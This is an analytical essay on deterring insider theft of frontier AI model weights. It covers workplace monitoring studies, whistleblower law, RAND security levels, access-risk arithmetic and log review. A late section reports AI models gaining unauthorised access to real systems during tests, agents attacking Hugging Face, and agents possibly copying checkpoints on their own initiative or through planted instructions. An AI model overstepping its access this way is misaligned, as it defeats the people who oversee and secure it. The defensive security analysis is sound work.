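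One task was to put a barcode sticker on each of the small metal covers that protect a chip. The official method took two hands and required workers to take each circuit board off its rack twice. The workers instead stuck the stickers on in batches first, which one of the students judged at least four times as fast. They returned to the official method when a supervisor approached, so the lines slowed down when managers watched them.

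Bernstein then ran an experiment based on a worker's idea. He randomly chose two of 16 lines and surrounded them with curtains for five months. Each line had a day and a night shift, so four teams worked behind curtains and 28 did not.

| Defect-free units per hour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Teams behind curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Other teams | 219.1 | 218.2 |

Output behind the curtains rose by 24.9 units an hour, or about 12%, relative to the other teams. Estimates that allow for differences between individual lines are lower, some as low as 14.5 units, or about 7%. Output also rose on the night shift, whose workers thought the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing, so the increase probably didn't come only from workers trying harder because they felt special. These results come from one factory with only two curtained lines.

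According to the workers, three changes contributed about equally: they could make quick adjustments when something went wrong, they could try out new ideas before having to defend them, and they wasted less time on interruptions and on hiding what they did. Over-deterrence fits the first two best. Before the curtains went up, for example, workers rarely learned their neighbours' jobs because moving around attracted attention. Once the curtains were up, they taught each other and could clear a bottleneck without waiting for an engineer.

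Some of what the workers hid did break rules. They cut the fingertips off protective gloves, and on at least one line a worker wrote the target on the whiteboard every hour regardless of actual output. A manager could reasonably worry about what else workers do behind a curtain. Bernstein counted only defect-free units, so the extra output did not come from passing faulty ones, but his figures would not capture faults that appear months later.

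### Researchers debugging a model

When a model gets worse during training, a researcher may open a dozen old checkpoints, copy one to another machine and run odd experiments on it late at night. This could look to a reviewer like preparation for theft. Like the factory workers, the researcher may not be able to justify each step in advance, because the experiments are meant to find out what works.

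However, the curtains blocked only people's view. Workers experimented even though the factory's computers still counted every unit and engineers still watched each line's performance from their desks. They had held back before because a manager might see an unfamiliar method and tell them off. Automatic recording therefore need not discourage research if nobody uses it to judge how researchers work.

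Unlike a count of finished phones, a log of commands reveals employees' methods. If a manager reads the log to see who wasted computing time on a failed experiment, it will have much the same effect as the open factory floor. Bernstein's later Harvard Business Review article, *The Transparency Trap* (2014), reports that employees sometimes stop experimenting altogether when they feel exposed.

Neither Penney nor Bernstein studied researchers, so the size of the effect at an AI company is unknown. A company that introduced access reviews to teams in random order to test deterrence could also measure this effect. If researchers on reviewed teams open fewer checkpoints and take longer to fix faults, the reviews are probably discouraging useful work. If they open fewer checkpoints but fix faults just as quickly, that would suggest they have given up only access they didn't need.

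### Whistleblowers and leakers

An employee who reports a danger to a regulator and one who sells secrets to a rival may both search for documents outside their own project, save copies and write to someone outside the company. They differ in who receives the documents and why, and the company may not learn either until later. Whistleblowers also have particular reason to fear detection, since the people they report may also decide their punishment.

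Over-deterrence of whistleblowing is harder to correct than over-deterrence of debugging. A company can sincerely tell its researchers that it approves of debugging, but staff have less reason to believe a promise to welcome reports to a regulator.

In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was using a "special version" of ChatGPT to find leakers. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news story about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the system, which has access to internal documents and to employees' Slack messages and email. The system looks for files or channels that contain the same information and suggests possible sources by listing who had access to them.

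The report relies on one unnamed person. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way or what makes this version of ChatGPT special. If the description is accurate, the system lists people who could have leaked, most of whom presumably did not. An employee who wants to stay off such lists would read less and join fewer channels, which is bad for both research and whistleblowing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's firing from OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate a leak from a safety concern. In 2023, after a hacker broke into the company's internal messaging system, Aschenbrenner warned the board in a memo that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him the following spring. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reports that the company denied the firing was connected to the memo, and that The Information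 attributed it to an alleged leak to journalists. The commentary *OpenAI #8* discusses Aschenbrenner's own account. He says the main official reason was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers, and that the company told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of giving him a warning.

The second dispute began around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI fired the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that Korbak says he had been the company's technical contact for an outside investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The three deny going beyond their jobs. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by whistleblower advocates, Koch (2026) relays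 Wang's account that she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

In an open letter, the three wrote that the firings and what OpenAI said about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three blame the firings, not a monitoring system. Their claim of a chilling effect is also the kind of evidence Solove warned about, because they have a stake in the dispute. But staff who can't tell which conversations the company permits will plausibly have fewer of them.

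### Legal protection in 2026

The law can reduce over-deterrence by making some disclosures safer. Which ones depends on what the employee reports and to whom.

| Law | What the report must be about | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | A violation of law | The government, or people inside the company with authority to act |
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act |
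| EU whistleblower directive, with the AI Act | A breach of the AI Act or of other EU law the directive covers | The company, the authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower protections cover dangers that are not yet illegal, but Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, object to its threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may therefore have to rely on general whistleblower law.

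SB 53 requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Monitoring could conflict with this requirement, because the channel is not actually anonymous if security software records who opened the reporting form.

California does not protect disclosures to the press or private organisations. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, who knows of no law that protects sharing information with an outside AI safety group and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. A company would struggle to keep any secret if staff could lawfully share it with any group that called itself a safety organisation. But outside evaluators may be the only people able to judge a technical warning, and without legal protection staff may not go to them.

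From 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive also covers breaches of the EU's AI Act. The directive allows public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It also protects whistleblowers from liability for obtaining the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. If the employer later dismisses them, it has to prove that it had another reason. An employer whose monitoring picks up a suspicious download therefore can't simply punish the download. These rules may do little for an employee in San Francisco, however.

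The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and it went to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues still described both as proposals in August. The 2025 bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also cover reports of security vulnerabilities, so it might help someone who warned, as Aschenbrenner did, that the company's secrets were easy to steal. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, notes that it would include former employees and contractors, who would only need to act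 in good faith.

Even a good whistleblower protection law leaves employees with much of their fear of retaliation. A dismissed whistleblower may wait years for a court to decide, and retaliation is hard to prove. Extensive monitoring could make it even harder to prove, because an employer that records everything can probably find some minor violation to give as the reason for a dismissal.

### The case for narrow monitoring

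A company that wants to protect its model weights can reply that it doesn't need to read anyone's messages, only to record who opens checkpoints and how much data leaves its machines. A whistleblower's evidence might be 10 megabytes of documents, while the weights in the earlier example take up a terabyte, or 100,000 times as much. A thief who sent 10 megabytes a day to pass the weights off as ordinary document traffic would need about 274 years to send them all. The company could therefore set its alarm threshold far above anything a whistleblower would send and still detect a theft of weights over the network.

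This is a strong reply, and Bernstein's experiment supports it, since workers behind the curtains experimented freely while computers counted their output. The reply answers most of the worry about whistleblowing and some of the worry about research. Researchers still have to open checkpoints to debug, so reviewers would need to know what normal debugging looks like and ask for an explanation before accusing anyone.

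But narrow monitoring would do almost nothing to protect research secrets, which can fit in a short message. A company that values those secrets as much as its weights will be tempted to read messages after all, and the system that The Information described would make this easy. The company would then have to weigh the secrets it might protect against the warnings it might never hear, without being able to count either.

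Employees also have to believe the monitoring is narrow. Someone who has read that their employer searches Slack for leakers may assume it also reads everything else, whatever the policy says. A company could have an outside auditor confirm what its systems collect, then share the result with staff. It would also have to not use checkpoint logs to find out who spoke to a journalist, because employees would have little reason to trust the limits if it did.

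## Monitoring staff who can reach frontier model weights

An AI company that keeps its monitoring narrow still has to decide whose access to record, how closely to review it and whom to keep away from the weights. RAND's 2024 report gives the most detailed public guidance. It describes five security levels, each a set of measures meant to stop attackers of a given strength, from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Protection against insiders starts only at level 3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at level 2.

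### RAND's recommendations for model weights

At level 3, the company tells employees that it monitors their interactions with the weights, "to create deterrence among nonaligned employees". The security team reads a sample of sessions while software looks for unusual ones. Everyone gets a background check, and people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems get extensive screening every six months. RAND suggests the company might also warn staff that it will aggressively prosecute tampering, and says having them sign a statement about this seems to improve compliance.

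Other level 3 measures restrict what people can do, whether or not monitoring deters them. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights.

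In one of RAND's examples of output limits, each approved researcher can take out 1 gigabyte a month, so one person would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. But a thief might not need the whole file. RAND warns that a version compressed to four bits per weight still works fairly well, and that a quarter of some models might be dangerous by itself. If the model uses one byte per weight, both together reduce the terabyte to 125 gigabytes, which one person could remove in about ten years, or someone who controlled 50 accounts in two and a half months. RAND also mentions a stricter limit of 1% of the weights per year for all users together. That would stop such a thief but leave each of 50 researchers with only about 17 megabytes a month.

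Level 4 adds logs that hardware prevents anyone from editing, a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the interface take effect, and occasional tests of employees' integrity. RAND admits that it is unclear how well such tests predict misconduct, but says that at least some forms deter it. At level 5, which RAND considered impossible to achieve in 2024, nobody works with the system alone.

These recommendations are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people, only two of them specialists in insider threats, and did not test whether the measures reduce theft. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher ones. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the "low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

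### RAND's recommendations for research secrets

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months because of such improvements. Experts consulted for the paper thought even the weakest attackers could obtain these secrets by exploiting people and poor procedures.

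| Level | Some of the measures aimed at staff |
|---|---|
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Screening of new staff, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Two-person access to the most sensitive secrets, compulsory holidays, job rotation, travel rules |
| 5 | Security clearance, no remote work on the secrets, nobody in more than one of the most secret projects |

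Compulsory holidays and job rotation can expose a scheme that needs constant attention, because the colleague who takes over the work may notice something odd. They would do little against someone who copies the weights once.

The main defence in this framework is compartmentalization, or dividing secrets so that each person knows only some of them. It limits what any one insider can reveal, including an agent planted by a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider such agents difficult to detect. Such agents also probably fear dismissal less than ordinary employees do, so a company has good reason to limit what they can reach.

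Strict compartments can hurt research, which often combines ideas from several projects. Experts mostly agreed that the higher levels would be costly but disagreed about whether the extra security was worth it.

### What AI laboratories have disclosed

Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. The company also publishes a policy on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation. Outsiders can read these promises, but they need access to the company's systems and staff to check whether it keeps them.

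*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times article of 24 November. The article reports that Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. OpenAI's head of corporate security, who joined in August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI also closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter.

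Anthropic told the Financial Times that it strictly vets staff, controls access and monitors insider risk. In a filing before its stock-market listing, it wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that states and competitors could pressure people after they join.

Former and current staff have described weaker controls at OpenAI. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, cites five people who say employees had raised concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. According to them, the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

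OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the weights. The complaints are therefore stronger evidence that research secrets are poorly protected than that weights are. The company also seems to be changing, as one person told Reuters that in August an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

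Outsiders have begun to examine some laboratories from within. In *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, Abdullahi (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, employee-level access to its systems for safety reviews. OpenAI announced in November that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. Reviews like these could include insider controls, but there is no public confirmation that they have.

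The most useful missing facts are how many people at each company can copy the weights, what share of their sessions the company reviews, and how often it detects a simulated theft. A company could let an auditor publish the first two as rough ranges without helping a thief much. The detection rate is more sensitive, because thieves would learn from a low rate that they are likely to succeed.

### How this setting differs from the ones researchers have studied

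The restaurant study covered more than 22,000 servers and bartenders, many of whom had chances to steal on every shift. The group of people who can copy a frontier model's weights may be thousands of times smaller, and most of them will never consider stealing the weights. A 22% fall in theft is a clear success for a restaurant, but an AI company could suffer a permanent loss from a single theft.

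The gains are also much larger, and a state may help the thief. In RAND's framework, a standard operation by a leading state is roughly equivalent to 100 specialists working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million. The most capable states can run more than 100 such operations a year. A recruiter with these resources can spend months finding out which staff have debts, a grievance or relatives abroad.

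An employee may not know who is behind the offer. RAND explains that recruiters can pose as anyone and adapt their story to the employee's beliefs. A recruiter might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the files will help slow it down. A monitoring notice about espionage may not deter this person, because they don't think of themselves as a spy.

Recruiters can also create their own leverage. They might pay an employee to copy one harmless-looking file, then reveal that this was a serious breach and threaten to report it unless the employee does more. Like other coerced insiders, the employee might be too afraid of punishment to come forward. Promising lenient treatment to employees who report their own small breaches early might prevent much larger ones, though no study described here has tested that.

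### Deterring people and reducing access

Suppose that 500 people can reach the weights and that each has a 0.1% chance of attempting to steal them in a given year. If each person has the same risk q, and the n people decide independently, the probability of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.001 and n = 500, this is 39%. The table shows how this changes if monitoring deters half of the attempts, if the company limits access to 50 people, or both.

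| | 500 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| No deterrence | 39% | 4.9% |
| Each person's risk halved | 22% | 2.5% |

Cutting the number of people with access by 90% helps more than halving each person's risk, partly because it is a bigger change. Halving the number of people with access would have almost exactly the same effect as halving each person's risk. The 90% cut and the halved risk also work well together, but would still leave a 22% chance of an attempt over ten years.

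The 0.1% is an assumption, since nobody knows the true figure. It also matters how the risk is distributed. If five people each have a 10% risk and the other 495 have none, the average is still 0.1% and the chance of an attempt is about the same, at 41%. But the effect of cutting access then depends on who loses it. The chance would fall to about 5% if the 50 people who keep access were chosen at random, but it would stay at 41% if the five were senior researchers who all kept theirs. Deterrence would also achieve nothing if those five did not respond to threats.

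Attempts may not be independent either. Suppose a foreign state targets the company in one year out of ten, each of the 500 people with access has a 1% chance of attempting a theft in that year, and nobody attempts one at any other time. The chance of at least one attempt in a randomly chosen year is then 10%. Halving each person's risk only reduces this to 9%, because when 500 people are under pressure, somebody will probably still give in. Giving only 50 people access reduces it to 4%.

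Reducing access could also make each remaining person a more attractive target. In the combined case, each of the 50 has a 0.05% risk. Suppose half of that risk came from outside recruiters, who now put ten times as much pressure on each person because they concentrate on 50 people instead of 500. Each person's risk rises to 0.275%, and the chance of an attempt rises from 2.5% to 13%. That is still lower than 22%, but a company that reduces access should give the remaining people more protection and an easy way to report an approach.

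These figures are for attempts, not successful thefts. Requiring a second person to approve each copy would stop many of the attempts. If 50 people each have an independent 0.05% chance of wanting to steal the weights in a given year, the chance that at least two of them want to in the same year is about 0.03%, and they would still have to find each other. Careless approval is a bigger danger than collusion. If approvers accept 20% of requests without checking them, a lone thief succeeds in about 0.5% of years, roughly 16 times the chance of there being two potential thieves in the same year. The company could measure carelessness by sending approvers a few improper requests and counting how many they accept.

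### Recording sessions and reviewing logs

Studies of other workplaces suggest ways to monitor access to checkpoints, but some have much better support than others. In the table, "tested" means that researchers recorded how people behaved after a similar measure was introduced, though never at an AI laboratory.

| Recommendation | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tell staff what the company records | Detected theft fell after restaurants adopted monitoring and told staff about it | Tested elsewhere |
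| Follow up violations promptly | Hospital staff rarely reoffended after an email the same night | Tested elsewhere, but not against a slower response |
| Show staff that reviewers exist | People lower their estimate of the risk after getting away with violations | Inferred |
| Limit monitoring to sensitive assets | Factory teams worked faster behind curtains | Inferred |
| Let people explain themselves | Theft rose less after a pay cut that managers explained well | Inferred |
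| Tighten access around departures | Many known thieves took files in their last 30 days | Inferred |

A notice could appear whenever a researcher opens a checkpoint. It should list what the company records (commands, files opened and the amount of data leaving the machine), who can read these records and how long the company keeps them. It can also state that reviewers check some sessions at random, without revealing which. A general sentence in the employment contract would be easier to write, but few people would remember it a year later.

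Someone then has to read the logs, which was the weakest step in the earlier example of a company that records almost everything. This is easier when fewer people have access. If 50 people each open a checkpoint 100 times a year, there are 5,000 sessions, or about 20 per working day. At 15 minutes per session, one reviewer could read them all in five hours a day. With 500 people, reading every session would take 50 hours a day, and the company would probably review only a sample. Restricting access can therefore strengthen deterrence among those who keep it.

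The reviewer could ask staff about unusual sessions the same day, naming the checkpoint and the time, and occasionally tell other staff that a review of their session found nothing wrong. If a transfer is still in progress, the system should stop it before anyone asks about it.

To avoid discouraging research and whistleblowing, the company should limit these logs to weights and other listed assets and use them only for security. If it also wants to monitor research secrets, it should announce a separate programme with its own rules, so that staff do not assume it uses every log for every purpose.

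A hearing should let an accused researcher see the relevant records and bring in a colleague who understands the experiment, not just reply to an email. Someone outside the security team should make the decision. Logs that nobody can edit would also help, because they protect the researcher from a false record as much as they protect the company from a thief who wants to hide a true one.

The company could remove an employee's access to the weights on the day they resign, unless their remaining work requires it, and review their sessions from the previous year. Doing this for everyone who resigns would avoid singling anyone out as a suspect. However, employees may wait longer to announce that they are leaving if they know they will lose access at once. The company would also still need regular reviews, since a thief may copy the files well before resigning, as Linwei Ding did.

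### When an AI agent uses a researcher's credentials

Staff at AI laboratories increasingly delegate technical work to AI agents. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic's researchers use an unreleased model heavily to write software and automate engineering. If an agent works under a researcher's credentials, the log may list the researcher's name beside a command that the researcher never typed or saw.

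If the log shows that an agent copied a checkpoint to an outside server, the researcher may have told it to, the agent may have chosen this step itself to finish another task, or an attacker may have hidden an instruction in a file it read. These explanations call for very different responses, and a thief can claim that one of the innocent ones is true.

The excuse is believable because models have done things nobody told them to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company attributed them to "a failure of operational security" and to faults in the models' behaviour. SC Media reports that Anthropic now rates the risk that models will tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions as "low", up from "very low".

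Doubt about who was responsible for a violation weakens deterrence. In the earlier chain of steps from violation to punishment, the company attributed 90% of recognised violations to the right person, and the chance of punishment was 3.4%. If AI agents make attribution harder and reduce the 90% to 50%, the chance of punishment falls to 1.9%. Managers may also be less willing to act when they suspect that an AI agent is to blame, which would reduce the chance of punishment further.

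A company could give each agent its own identity, link that identity to the person who started it, and keep records of both the instructions the agent received and the commands it ran. It could also bar agents from approving copies of the weights, so that the second approval always comes from a person. These suggestions are inferences from how attribution works, and their effect on theft is unknown.

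Some of the necessary records may already exist. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. The change followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, which showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees warned top executives, months before OpenAI's models went out of control, that the company was not appropriately monitoring new models during testing. Given those warnings, outsiders should want to check whether OpenAI is doing the monitoring it now describes.

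Agents also make it easier to find secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI tool with broad access could show restricted material to someone not authorized to see it. The engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI allegedly used such a tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Reuters notes that the company's dense shared code may once have deterred some attackers, but agents can now search it. Limiting a tool to material its user is allowed to read would remove part of this risk.

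### Monitoring or restricting access

Some security researchers think the main problem is how much employees can access. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report calls for tighter controls on access to sensitive information after the arrest at OpenAI. One can go further and argue that only restricted access and two-person approval are adequate for weights. Deterrence depends on what each person believes, fears and wants, which the company cannot observe. It fails against people who expect a foreign state to protect them or who care more about a cause than about prison. Whatever their motives, people who cannot copy the weights can steal them only by persuading or tricking someone else.

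Supporters of monitoring can reply that somebody must still have access. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and studying models needs full access to the weights, so a strict ban on such access would stop useful research, including safety research. Competition also makes companies reluctant to accept delays. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If restrictions are too inconvenient, staff may share accounts or keep extra copies, and the company will need monitoring to notice. Monitoring is also cheaper to introduce, and the studies of restaurants and hospitals show that it can change behaviour without preventing anyone from doing their job.

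For weights, the case for restricting access is stronger. The successful field studies reduced frequent misconduct but never eliminated it, and a company has to prevent every theft of its weights. Restriction also works on the insiders who are hardest to deter. But it still depends on somebody reviewing records, because the second person in a two-person approval has to check requests carefully, and the company has to notice when someone gets around its list of authorised users.

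RAND's level 3 calls for two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Deterrence can't be one of those layers, because it doesn't stop an insider who has decided to accept the risk. A company could use output limits and two-person approval as its two layers, and use monitoring that staff know about to reduce the number of people who try to get past them. It would still have to check that the two layers are independent, since an administrator who can change both the output limit and the list of approvers could single-handedly defeat both.
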